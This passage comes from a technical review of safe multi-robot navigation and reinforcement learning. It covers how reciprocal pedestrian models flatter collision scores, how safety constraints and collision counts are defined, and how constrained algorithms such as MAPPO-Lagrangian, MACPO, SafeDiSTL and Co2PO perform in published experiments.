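The other model is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha published in 2011. It looks ahead a few seconds and finds all the relative velocities at which two people, A and B, would collide. It then finds u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision, and makes each of them responsible for half of it. A may choose only a velocity v that satisfies

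(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0,

where v_A is A's current velocity and n is the direction that leads out of the dangerous set. Among the velocities that satisfy this condition for every neighbour, A picks the one closest to the velocity A would prefer. B does the same, and the two halves add up to u.

*SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator in which the user can choose whether the simulated people take the robot into account, and can restrict each person's field of view. These settings can change a robot's collision score even if the robot stays the same.

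### The person who does half the avoiding

In a variant of the corridor example, a person replaces the second robot. The robot is 3 metres from the recess, the person is 4 metres from it on the other side, and both move towards it at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 3 seconds to reach the recess and another 2 to turn into it, so it clears the corridor after 5 seconds. The person reaches the recess after 4 seconds. To avoid a collision, the robot must clear the corridor sooner, the person must arrive later, or both, by a total of at least 1 second.

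A reciprocal person makes up half of the time shortfall by slowing to 0.89 metres per second and arriving after 4.5 seconds. The robot must then cover its 3 metres in 2.5 seconds, and at 1.2 metres per second it gets clear just in time. ORCA splits a change in velocity between the two, rather than a delay, but the sharing affects the robot's score in the same way.

A real person reading a phone keeps walking and arrives after 4 seconds, half a second before the robot is clear. The robot would have had to drive at 1.5 metres per second to avoid this person. The collision cost did not train it to go that fast, because the cost was already zero at 1.2 metres per second. If one person in ten fails to slow down, a robot with no collisions in 100 simulated encounters would have about ten in 100 real ones. That would use up the whole of a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode.

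A simulated pedestrian controlled by ORCA recalculates at every step and makes about half of the change still needed to avoid a collision. If the robot does nothing, these changes add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which approaches 1, so given enough time and space, the pedestrian does nearly all the avoiding. A robot that ignores people can therefore have the same collision-free record as a careful one.

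A robot using ORCA makes half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision and assumes the other party will make the rest, so it can collide with people who don't react to it. *Multi-subgoal Robot Navigation in Crowds with History Information and Interactions* (2022) reports 500 simulated tests in which an ORCA robot moved among five people who ignored it. The robot collided in 56.6% of the tests, while RGL, a learned method, collided in 4% under the same conditions.

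### Crowds that ignore the robot

Many researchers remove this bias by making the robot invisible to the simulated people. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes both visible and invisible robots, and considers the visible robot more realistic because people and robots affect each other. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated people avoid one another but not the robot, so it cannot drive aggressively and rely on them to move aside. The robot in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) is invisible in training and visible in testing. The policy therefore has to learn to avoid people without their help, but its test score again depends partly on people avoiding the robot.

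*Attention Graph for Multi-Robot Social Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Escudie, Matignon and Saraydaryan, 2024) introduces MultiCrowdNav, which extends a single-robot crowd simulator to teams of robots. The simulated people start on a circle and cross to the other side, using ORCA or social forces to avoid each other. MultiCrowdNav uses the invisible setting, in which people do not react to the robots.

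After training with five robots and 20 people, 3% of robots collided when each moved through the crowd alone, and 8% collided when five or ten moved through it at once. Going from five robots to ten therefore doubled the expected number that collided in each episode from 0.4 to 0.8, and hospital managers would care about this number. The total number of impacts could be higher, because the simulator counts only a robot's first collision and none after the robot has reached its goal.

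Escudie and colleagues then changed the pedestrians' behaviour without retraining the robots. With three robots and 17 ORCA pedestrians, the collision rate was 7%, but it rose to 33% when the pedestrians had a limited field of view. The pedestrians ignored the robots in both cases, so the increase did not come from losing their help in avoiding collisions. The researchers attribute it to less predictable movement, far from anything in training. Making simulated people ignore the robots therefore removes one source of overly favourable results but leaves another, the regular motion of people who can see all around them.

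A score can also be too harsh if simulated people cannot see the robot, because they will walk into it even when it has stopped, which most people in a corridor would not do. MultiCrowdNav cannot show how much this matters in narrow passages, because its crowds move in open space. Escudie and colleagues leave corridors, rooms and physical robots to future work.

### Simulated people compared with real ones

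Changing the pedestrian model can also change which robot controller looks best. In *SICNav* (2023), RGL reached its goal in 17% of runs among five social-force pedestrians, while the paper's proposed planner succeeded in every run. RGL had succeeded in 93% of the 2022 tests among ORCA pedestrians, although other differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gap.

In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated people and kept everything else the same. They gave an AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, descriptions of 600 invented people and asked it how each would respond to a robot in eight situations. They converted the answers into settings such as walking speed, preferred distance and readiness to yield, then ran three robot controllers through 7,488 simulated trials.

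In one comparison, the researchers gave 202 of the invented people a deadline and changed nothing else about them. This reversed the order of pairs of controllers in 8.6% of cases when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% when they were ranked by how much the robot delayed pedestrians. The controller that yielded early caused less delay than the purely reactive one on average across all trials, but a deadline increased the delay it caused. It also had the highest rate of collisions with pedestrians, at 5.4%, compared with 2.6% and 2.1% for the other two. A robot that causes little delay in a test with unhurried visitors may therefore be a poor choice for a ward of hurried nurses. The invented people do not represent any real population, so the percentages show that rankings can change, but not how often they would change in a hospital.

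Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, using pedestrians' paths extracted from 44 walking-tour videos filmed in 29 cities. They trained one policy among simulated pedestrians that replayed these paths, another among social-force pedestrians, and a third among pedestrians controlled by Trajectron++, a model that learns to predict human movement. They then tested each policy with all three kinds of pedestrians in the same 2,155 scenes, from cities not used in training. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot hit a pedestrian.

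| Policy trained among | Tested among recorded people | Tested among social-force people | Tested among Trajectron++ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Social-force people | 21.1% | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Trajectron++ people | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.2% |

Every policy collided with people whose movements were replayed from recordings two to three times as often as with people simulated by a social-force model. A policy trained with the social-force model had a collision rate of 7.6% when tested with that model and 21.1% when tested with recorded movements, so a developer who used only the social-force model would have missed the higher rate.

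Recorded people cannot react to the robot, which could explain part of this difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because people simulated by Trajectron++ can react, and collision rates with them were almost the same as with the recordings.

The absolute figures are less certain than the comparison. When Wang and colleagues made the simulated robot follow the path of the person who filmed each video, the simulator recorded a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes. The people filming presumably didn't collide with pedestrians that often. The robot's body may take up more room than a walker's, people may pass more closely than the collision rule allows, or the positions estimated from the video may be wrong.

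The researchers also ran the policies on a four-legged robot in one indoor and one outdoor scene, with people acting out five scripted encounters in each. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of a person. The policy trained on recordings succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and the one trained with Trajectron++ succeeded in 15. A conventional controller that treated people as obstacles and ignored their speed succeeded in 8. The researchers did not test the social-force policy on the robot, so the trials do not show whether its high collision rate would carry over to real people.

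The policy trained on recordings failed once, when a person walked towards the robot and it could not move away in time. Its hardware limited it to 0.5 metres per second, well below its usual speeds in training. As in the corridor example, avoiding the person required a speed that the robot did not reach.

Trials with real people can't test different robot controllers under quite the same conditions because, as *Ratatouille* (2025) points out, people would respond differently to the first controller they met and the last. Simulation can repeat an encounter exactly, which is why researchers continue to use it despite the differences in how simulated people move. Wang and colleagues' trials also involved only one robot at a time, so they provide evidence about how a robot passes a person, but not about how two robots and a person would share a doorway.

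## How a safety rule is written down and scored

Turning a rule such as "do not collide" into a number takes several decisions, each of which can change whether a team of robots passes. A researcher first has to decide whether only contact counts as a violation or a close approach does too, as in Wang and colleagues' trials with the four-legged robot. The researcher also has to decide how to add up violations, which robot they count against and how many are too many.

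### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose the two robots in the narrow corridor have to keep their centres at least 0.6 metres apart. If D(s) is the distance between them in state s, the constraint function

h(s) = 0.6 − D(s)

is at most 0 when the state is safe and positive when it is not. The simplest cost cₜ is 1 at each step where h is positive and 0 otherwise.

One option is to subtract this cost from the reward:

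r′ₜ = rₜ − λcₜ,

where λ is the penalty for one unsafe step. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, used penalties to train two robots that carry finished parts from machines to a storage area. A robot earns 15 points for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it. It loses 25 points when a collision begins and 1 point for each step that the collision lasts, because the researchers considered preventing collisions more important than recovering from them.

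A penalty is a poor way to express a fixed limit, such as at most one collision in ten episodes. The researcher has to find a penalty weight λ that produces that rate, and the right λ changes if deliveries become more valuable or the floor more crowded. Tomilin and colleagues tested an algorithm that subtracts the cost from the reward, and its policies stayed within the cost budget on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training to meet the budget succeeded on seven tasks at the easiest level and all eight at the other two, although it earned low rewards.

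The constrained Markov game instead keeps the cost separate and gives it an average budget b:

E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b.

A limit on the average across episodes suits quantities that matter only in total over many episodes, such as wear on the wheels, but is less suitable when every trip must stay within the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the limit applies only to the average, the car can meet it and still run out of power on half its trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total must stay within the limit in every episode with probability 1.

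An average budget also cannot express a limit on the share of episodes with a violation. Suppose a hospital allows robots to come too close to each other on at most 10% of trips. Team A does so on 5% of trips, for ten steps each time, and team B on 50% of trips, for one step each time. Without discounting, both have a mean cost of 0.5 per trip. The hospital would accept only team A, but under any average budget, either both teams pass or both fail.

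A strict enough budget limits the share of trips with a violation. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most 10% of trips have a violation, but it also rejects team A. The guarantee no longer holds if later violations are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps into a trip counts as only 0.37, so a team could have one on 27% of its trips and still meet the budget.

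*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit directly on the share of unsafe episodes. It gives each episode the value 1 − δ − I, where δ is the permitted share of unsafe episodes and I is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. The average of this value is at most 0 exactly when the probability of a fully safe episode is at least 1 − δ.

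The rule that allows no violations, which safety filters often enforce, applies to the constraint function at every step:

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t.

Wachi and colleagues also list a similar-looking but much weaker rule that limits only the expected cost at each step. With a limit of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, a team could still average one collision per episode.

Researchers can turn h into a cost in several ways. In Gu and colleagues' ant tasks, the cost is 1 at every step in which the robot is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. This all-or-nothing cost is the same for a step spent one centimetre too close as for a step in a head-on crash. Some of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks use a graded cost such as max(0, h), which grows with the size of the violation. Ten steps at one centimetre too close then add up to the same cost as one step at ten centimetres too close. Neither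 kind of cost takes the speed of impact into account.

A function of the robots' current positions cannot express a rule about the order of events. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor, and a robot that pulls into a recess must stay there until the other has passed. Both robots are allowed to be in the corridor at the start of an episode, but after one has pulled in, the same positions would mean that it came out too early. To express this rule, the designer would have to add a record of past events to the state.

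Signal temporal logic, which Zheng and colleagues use in SafeDiSTL, can express such rules by combining conditions on measured quantities with words about time. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment of a stated period. "Until" means one condition holds up to the moment a second becomes true, which must happen within the period. The rule for the recess becomes "robot B is in the recess until robot A has passed". It fails if B leaves before A has passed or if A does not pass within the period.

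The logic also provides a measure called robustness, which is positive if the robots kept the rule and negative if they broke it. For "always h ≤ 0" it is the smallest safety margin in the episode:

ρ = minₜ [−h(sₜ)].

If the robots' closest approach is 0.75 metres, ρ is 0.15, and if it is 0.55 metres, ρ is −0.05. Twenty approaches to 0.55 metres also give −0.05, because ρ depends only on the worst moment. The logic is therefore poorly suited to limits on totals, such as a rule that robots may spend at most 2% of a shift within a metre of people.

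### Who incurs the cost in a team

In Gu and colleagues' model, each robot has its own costs and budgets, so a dangerous robot exceeds its own budget even if the others behave safely. Zheng and colleagues give the whole team one cost and one budget, which suits limits on damage to a shared load.

A third approach is to average over the agents. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, do this, following the convention of SafePO, a collection of safe-learning algorithms for Safety-Gymnasium. The cost of an episode with n agents is

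C = Σₜ (1/n) Σᵢ cⁱₜ.

When several agents control one body and all receive the same cost, averaging their costs changes nothing. With separate robots, averaging can hide a dangerous one. Suppose a team of four has a budget of 25, the figure Ji and colleagues set for their speed limits, and each step in a hazard has a cost of 1. If one robot spends 100 steps of every episode in a hazard and the other three spend none, the average is exactly 25 and the team passes. Adding four careful robots would let the dangerous one spend 200 steps there.

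### Dividing a shared violation

A shared team cost avoids this dilution, but it does not show which robot should change its behaviour. SafeDiSTL, a method Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, divides the cost among the robots according to how strongly each one's action affects the violation.

1. After each episode, the program works out how far the team was over the limit at each step. This is max(0, h), using the largest h if there are several rules.
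2. It charges a step only for the amount by which the violation exceeds the worst one so far. If a load overlaps the safety zone around an obstacle by 2, 5, 3 and 6 centimetres in successive steps, the charges Δcₜ are 2, 3, 0 and 1. They add up to 6, the worst violation in the episode.
3. It differentiates a smoothed version of the robustness through the simulator's equations of motion. The result, zᵢ,ₜ, is the size of the effect that a small change in agent i's action at step t would have had on the episode's safety margin.
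4. It divides each charge among the N agents in proportion to these effects:

   c̃ᵢ,ₜ = N Δcₜ · zᵢ,ₜ / Σⱼ zⱼ,ₜ.

If the shared cost is 3 and three robots have effects of 3, 1 and 1, their individual costs are 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The average is still 3, so the division changes each robot's cost but not the team's total. Each robot learns from its individual cost, while the program compares the shared cost with the team's budget.

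In the main test, three agents pushed a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times and tested every team on 500 episodes per condition. The table compares SafeDiSTL with MAPPO, which learns from reward alone, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost budget. The equal-shares row shows the most successful of four versions that divided the cost equally. "Kept" is the percentage of episodes in which the package stayed clear of obstacles, and "both" is the percentage in which it also reached the goal.

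| Method | 1 obstacle: kept | Both | 2 obstacles: kept | Both | 3 obstacles: kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 | 7.0 | 22.8 | 4.5 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| Equal shares | 75.3 | 5.6 | 73.3 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 0.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 | 35.6 | 55.4 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

The equal-shares row isolates the effect of the division better than the MAPPO-Lagrangian row, because MAPPO-Lagrangian also gave each agent a separate network. With equal shares, the agents usually kept the package clear but rarely delivered it. With SafeDiSTL, they delivered it safely far more often when there were one or two obstacles. With three obstacles, the SafeDiSTL agents broke the rule in more than 80% of episodes, slightly more often than the MAPPO-Lagrangian agents.

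In a second task, four agents had to pass through two barriers without losing radio contact. SafeDiSTL's teams reached the goal and stayed connected in 43.9% of episodes, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Collisions between agents or with obstacles did not count as violations, so these figures do not measure collisions.

The third task was to control traffic flowing into a shared central area without overloading it. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO and almost eliminated overloads, while MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 42%. But a version that divided the penalty equally completed 79% with about as little overloading, so dividing it by influence brought no clear benefit here. A version that also divided the penalty equally but penalized every unsafe step completed only 39%, so the improvement in this task seems to come mainly from penalizing a violation only when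 it was worse than any earlier one.

SafeDiSTL needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate, which is hard to provide when robots often touch objects. It also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot pushing the load away from an obstacle can receive as high a cost as one pushing it towards the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

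### Common scores

Researchers regularly pause training to test the current policies. In the table, Ĉ(t) and R̂(t) are the mean cost and mean return per episode in the test at checkpoint t, C is the cost of a single episode, and b is the budget.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Final cost | Ĉ at the last checkpoint |
| Peak cost | maxₜ Ĉ(t) |
| Share of episodes over budget | (episodes with C > b) / (all test episodes) |
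| Feasible return | The highest R̂(t) among checkpoints with Ĉ(t) ≤ b |
| Safety rate per agent | (robot-episodes without a violation) / (robots × episodes) |
| Safety score | 1 / (1 + collisions / parts handled) |
| Cumulative violation | (1/b) × the average of max(0, Ĉ(t) − b) over training |

The first four definitions come from Patel and Truong. The safety score comes from Abdalwhab and colleagues, who count a part once when a robot collects it and again when a robot delivers it. Cumulative violation comes from Tomilin and colleagues.

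Feasible return may describe a policy that training later replaced with a more dangerous one. On Patel and Truong's velocity tasks, MAPPO has a higher feasible return than MACPO, a constrained algorithm from Gu and colleagues (866 versus 738), but also a much higher final cost (525 versus 7). Comparing feasible return alone would therefore favor the algorithm that ended up far less safe.

A large team can have a high safety rate per agent and still have collisions in many episodes. When ten of Escudie and colleagues' robots moved through a crowd, 8% of them collided, a safety rate of 92%. If collisions were independent, all ten robots would get through safely in only 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43% of episodes.

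### One contact, three counts

Suppose the corridor robots complete ten episodes with a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode. In each episode, both robots collect and deliver a parcel, so the team handles 40 parcels by Abdalwhab and colleagues' method of counting. The only contact is between the two robots in one episode, and it lasts ten steps.

| Method of counting | Collisions | Mean per episode | Verdict | Safety score |
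|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per contact | 1 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.98 |
| Once for each robot involved | 2 | 0.2 | Fail | 0.95 |
| Once per step of contact | 10 | 1.0 | Fail | 0.80 |

Averaging the count of 2 over the two robots gives 1, so the team passes again. It also passes if each robot has its own budget of 0.1, or if the rule allows violations in at most 10% of episodes, but it fails any rule that must hold at every step.

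The count per step also depends on the simulator's step length. One second of contact counts as 10 collisions with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 20 with steps of 0.05 seconds. Counting each contact once avoids this problem, but robots that bounce apart for a moment and touch again are then counted as colliding twice, while robots that stay pressed together for a minute are counted only once. A published collision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule and the step length.

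This log's per-agent safety rate is 90%, because two of the 20 robot-episodes include a contact. If one robot had scraped a shelf instead, the rate would be 95%, but the share of episodes with a contact would be the same.

### Collisions relative to work done

Abdalwhab and colleagues introduced the safety score because a team can reduce its collisions by doing less work. Dividing by the number of parts handled corrects for this, but it also allows the score to improve while collisions rise. A team with 4 collisions and 40 parts handled scores 0.91. If it speeds up and has 6 collisions while handling 80 parts in the same period, its score rises to 0.93, even though people working nearby would face 50% more collisions.

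A higher score need not mean fewer collisions, as a small example from Abdalwhab and colleagues' results shows. An earlier method, SMAPPO, averaged 1.99 collisions per episode and scored 0.75. A version of their new method without laser scanners averaged 2.04 collisions but scored 0.77, because it handled more parts. The difference in collisions is within the variation between training runs, so it does not show that the second team of robots was more dangerous.

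The absolute score can also be misleading. The full version of the new method had the best score, 0.81, with 1.69 collisions per episode. An episode represents 15 seconds of work, so the simulator recorded a collision about every nine seconds. Many of these were probably near misses, because the researchers drew a circle around each object and counted any overlap between circles, even if the objects did not touch. They also counted each overlap between two robots twice. Publishing collisions per hour next to the score would make the danger easier to judge.

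### Harm during training

Final cost measures only how the policies behave at the end of training. Patel and Truong's method, Co2PO, lets agents share warnings when they predict danger. On the velocity tasks, its final cost averaged 12.3, but its peak cost averaged 231. MAPPO-Lagrangian's final cost averaged 1.5 and its peak cost averaged 2. Patel and Truong tolerated early violations so that the agents could explore, and Co2PO achieved a feasible return about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

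Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where a simulated humanoid has to obey a speed limit. All four constrained algorithms in their comparison finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. For one of those three, P3O, the excess averaged over all of training was larger than the budget itself.

These violations would matter if the robots kept learning in a real building. Even the peak cost could then underestimate the harm, because Patel and Truong measure it in periodic tests with random exploration switched off, whereas a robot that is still learning also tries random actions.

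## Training a team to stay within a cost budget

Most comparisons of budget-based training include two algorithms that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021. MAPPO-Lagrangian turns cost into a penalty whose weight rises while the team exceeds its budget. MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays under the limit. Both are designed to keep average cost within the budget set in the constrained Markov game, not to prevent every violation.

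### A penalty with an adjustable weight

The Lagrangian method combines return and cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

J(π) is the expected return of the team's policies π, C(π) is their expected cost, b is the budget and λ is the multiplier, which is never negative. Training changes the policies to raise the score, and changes the multiplier according to the measured cost Ĉ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)),

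where η is a step size. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, a measured cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15 and a measured cost of 10 lowers it by 0.15. The researcher therefore sets the budget, and training searches for the penalty weight that goes with it.

Gu and colleagues explain the method by considering the lowest score a policy could get if λ could take any value. A large enough λ makes the score of an over-budget policy arbitrarily low, but a policy within budget gets its lowest score at λ = 0, where the score equals the return. The policy with the highest worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest return among those within budget.

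MAPPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to a team in five steps:

1. The robots run a batch of episodes with their current policies.
2. For each recorded action, critics estimate the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A꜀, which are the extra return and extra cost that the action led to compared with what the critics expected.
3. The program puts the agents in a random order. It adjusts the first agent's policy to make actions with a high value of A − λA꜀ more likely. A clipping rule removes any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than about 20%.
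4. After each of five passes over the data, the program raises λ if the agent's estimated cost is over its limit and lowers it otherwise.
5. Before it moves to the next agent, the program reweights the reward advantages to reflect what the updated agents would now do.

Small choices in the code can change how strongly the penalty works. The published pseudocode resets λ to 0 for each agent at the start of every round, so the penalty cannot build up during training. The same paper lists a Lagrangian coefficient of 0.78 in its settings, and Patel and Truong start the multiplier at 0.78 when they run the algorithm.

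### A budget met by alternating between two policies

Suppose a team can follow a fast policy with a return of 100 and a cost of 40, or a careful policy with a return of 70 and a cost of 10. The budget is 25.

| Multiplier | Score of the fast policy | Score of the careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 1.2 | 82 | 88 |

The two policies tie at λ = 1. A team that uses each of them in half its episodes has an average return of 85 and an average cost of 25, so it meets the budget. If every fast episode has a cost of 40, half of the team's episodes still exceed the budget.

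Training may never settle on this mixture. With η = 0.02, the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 per round while the team uses the fast policy. At 1.2 the careful policy scores higher, so the team switches to it and the multiplier drops to 0.9. The fast policy then scores higher again, and the team keeps alternating between the two. Its average cost over training approaches 25, but an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a team whose cost is either 40 or 10.

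*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) points out that a team's highest-scoring policy may break the constraint even when the right multiplier is known. At λ = 1, the fast policy has the highest possible score but is 15 over budget. According to the paper, this is expected to matter little during learning because the multiplier keeps responding to violations. That is reasonable for the average over training, but robots in a building run one saved policy, which may itself be over budget.

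In principle, the mixture solves the problem for a single learner. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies that can choose at random, the best penalised score equals the best return within the budget. In the example, both are 85.

Keeping a team within budget is also harder because robots that act separately make their random choices separately. Suppose the fast plan and the careful plan each work only if both robots follow it, and a mismatch costs 60. If each robot tosses its own coin, both follow the fast plan in a quarter of episodes, both follow the careful plan in another quarter, and they mismatch in half. The average cost is 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 42.5, far over the budget. If both robots instead received the result of a single coin toss at the start of each episode, the average would return to 25.

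Because of such effects, the best value of the penalised problem can be higher than anything the team can achieve within its budget. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that constrained multi-agent problems can have this gap. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, accept the gap as a limitation of their multiplier and use the penalty only to guide training.

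### One agent at a time, in small steps

MACPO tries to keep the team within budget at each update instead of correcting it afterwards. It also updates the agents one at a time in a random order, which affects the reward. Suppose two robots are waiting on either side of a bottleneck. The team gains 1 if one of them goes and loses 2 if both go. If both robots are updated at once, each update treats the other robot as still waiting, so both go and the team loses 2. If robot A is updated first, it goes, and robot B's update takes this into account. B keeps waiting because going would change the team's result from +1 to −2.

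For each agent in turn, MACPO looks for a change x in the parameters of the agent's neural network that solves

maximize gᵀx, subject to e + qᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here gᵀx is the estimated gain in return, e is the agent's current cost minus its budget, and qᵀx is the estimated change in that cost. The last condition limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. H describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters, and δ is the largest average change allowed.

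These estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so the algorithm checks the proposed step against the recorded episodes before accepting it. Suppose the agent's cost is 24, its budget is 25 and the full step would bring the cost to 27. A line search tries smaller versions of the step. Half the step gives 25.5, which is too high. A quarter gives 24.75, and the algorithm accepts it if the estimated return also improves. When the agent is over budget and no acceptable step exists, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

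### MACPO's theorem and the program people run

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm has two properties at every iteration k:

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ), and Jⁱⱼ(πₖ) ≤ cⁱⱼ for every agent i and rule j.

The team's return never falls, and no agent's expected cost ever exceeds its budget. The proof rests on a bound for agent i's cost after all the agents have changed their policies:

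new cost ≤ old cost + Lᵢ + ν Σₕ Dₕ, with ν = 4γ max|A꜀| / (1 − γ)².

Lᵢ is the estimated effect of agent i's own change. Dₕ measures how much agent h's action probabilities have changed in the state where they changed most.

Lᵢ leaves out the other agents because, in the constrained Markov game, each agent's cost depends directly only on the state and its own action. If robot B learns to turn across robot A's path, it raises A's cost by changing the states that follow, and only the last term accounts for this. That term is large unless every agent changes very little. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If agent i is 1 unit under its budget and Lᵢ is 0, all the agents' changes together may total at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. In experiments with walking robots, Gu and colleagues set δ to 0.0065 for each agent, about 260 times that total, and applied it to the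 average change across states instead of the largest.

The practical algorithm departs from the proof in other ways too:

| Idealised algorithm | Practical MACPO |
|---|---|
| Exact advantages for every state and action | Estimates from a batch of episodes |
| Policies that depend on the full state | Policies that depend on each agent's observations |
| An exact solution to each agent's problem | An approximate solution, followed by a line search |
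| A margin that protects the other agents' budgets | A check on the updating agent's own costs |
| A starting team that is within every budget | Any starting team, with recovery steps |

The last row matters because a team that begins over budget breaks the second property at iteration 0. The recovery step is designed to bring such a team back within its limits, but the theorem does not establish how long that takes.

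Later runs show that the practical algorithm can exceed its cost limits. Shmueli and Shperberg trained MACPO for 10 million steps on two divisions of the simulated ant. Its cost averaged 1.2 under a limit of 0.2 and 3.4 under a limit of 1. MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses the softer penalty, met both limits after the same amount of training.

### The first experiments

In 2021, Gu and colleagues tested the two algorithms on three kinds of simulated walking robot, dividing each robot among agents in three ways. They compared the algorithms with IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which learn from reward alone, and trained each method five times. The ant tasks had strict cost limits of 0.2, with each unsafe step adding a cost of 1.

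Both constrained algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started with unsafe policies and soon reached costs near zero, while the other three exceeded the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's cost fell more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was sometimes slower to come under the limit, which the researchers attributed to having only five passes per round to adjust the multiplier. It generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than the unconstrained MAPPO. Neither constrained algorithm earned more than HAPPO on any task.

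The researchers also reported near-zero costs in TwoArmPegInHole, the arm task with two complete robots. Its cost is 1 when the peg enters an unsafe zone around the hole, so the result covers the insertion but would not reveal a collision between the arms elsewhere. These experiments showed that agents with separate policies can learn to respect a shared body's limits. The researchers left tests on physical robots to future work.

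### Warnings between agents

Both algorithms respond to costs after the team has incurred them. Co2PO, which Patel and Truong published in February 2026, adds a way for agents to warn each other beforehand:

1. From its own observation, each agent predicts the probability that it will incur a cost above 0.1 within the next few steps.
2. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned description of its intentions, a signal for yielding and the predicted probability of danger.
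3. Each agent reads up to three messages, choosing the ones from agents whose states are most similar to its own.
4. It then picks an action based on its observation and the messages.

Training uses a Lagrangian penalty. It also teaches the agents to predict danger from recorded costs and applies a small penalty for each message. The threshold for posting adjusts automatically so that agents post messages at about 5% of steps.

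Patel and Truong trained each method three times for 3 million steps per run. In four of the seven tasks, several agents control one robot under a speed limit, with a cost budget of 25. The table gives the average return and cost at the end of training.

| Task | HAPPO: return | Cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: return | Cost | MACPO: return | Cost | Co2PO: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
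| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 2,878 | 532 | 1,882 | 1.1 | 657 | 0.5 | 2,018 | 15.2 |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 3,249 | 740 | 1,754 | 2.2 | 1,159 | 25.3 | 1,829 | 8.9 |
| 2x4 Ant | 2,041 | 428 | 1,038 | 1.4 | 378 | 0.5 | 1,330 | 13.8 |
| 4x2 Ant | 1,966 | 445 | 1,253 | 1.5 | 459 | 1.5 | 1,308 | 11.3 |

Co2PO earned more reward than the other constrained methods on all four tasks, and it used more of the cost budget than MAPPO-Lagrangian on each. MAPPO-Lagrangian's average cost stayed around 1 or 2 when the budget allowed 25, which suggests that its penalty was heavier than necessary.

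MAPPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.78 and Co2PO with 0.1, and Co2PO's policies had a learning rate more than five times as high, so Co2PO's higher return doesn't by itself show that warnings helped. Better evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and retrain. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's best return within budget fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on 2x3 HalfCheetah and from 1,468 to 1,365 on 4x2 Ant, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. When agents posted at every step, the returns were 1,915 and 1,284, so constant messages helped no more than having no blackboard. These results suggest that selective messages help, but each version was run only three times.

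The lower starting penalty probably contributed to Co2PO's violations early in training. The size of these violations is uncertain because the average peak cost of 231 given earlier comes from the summary table, while the four peaks in the full table range from 126 to 154. Teams trained with Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to come within budget, and on the slowest task this happened only shortly before training ended.

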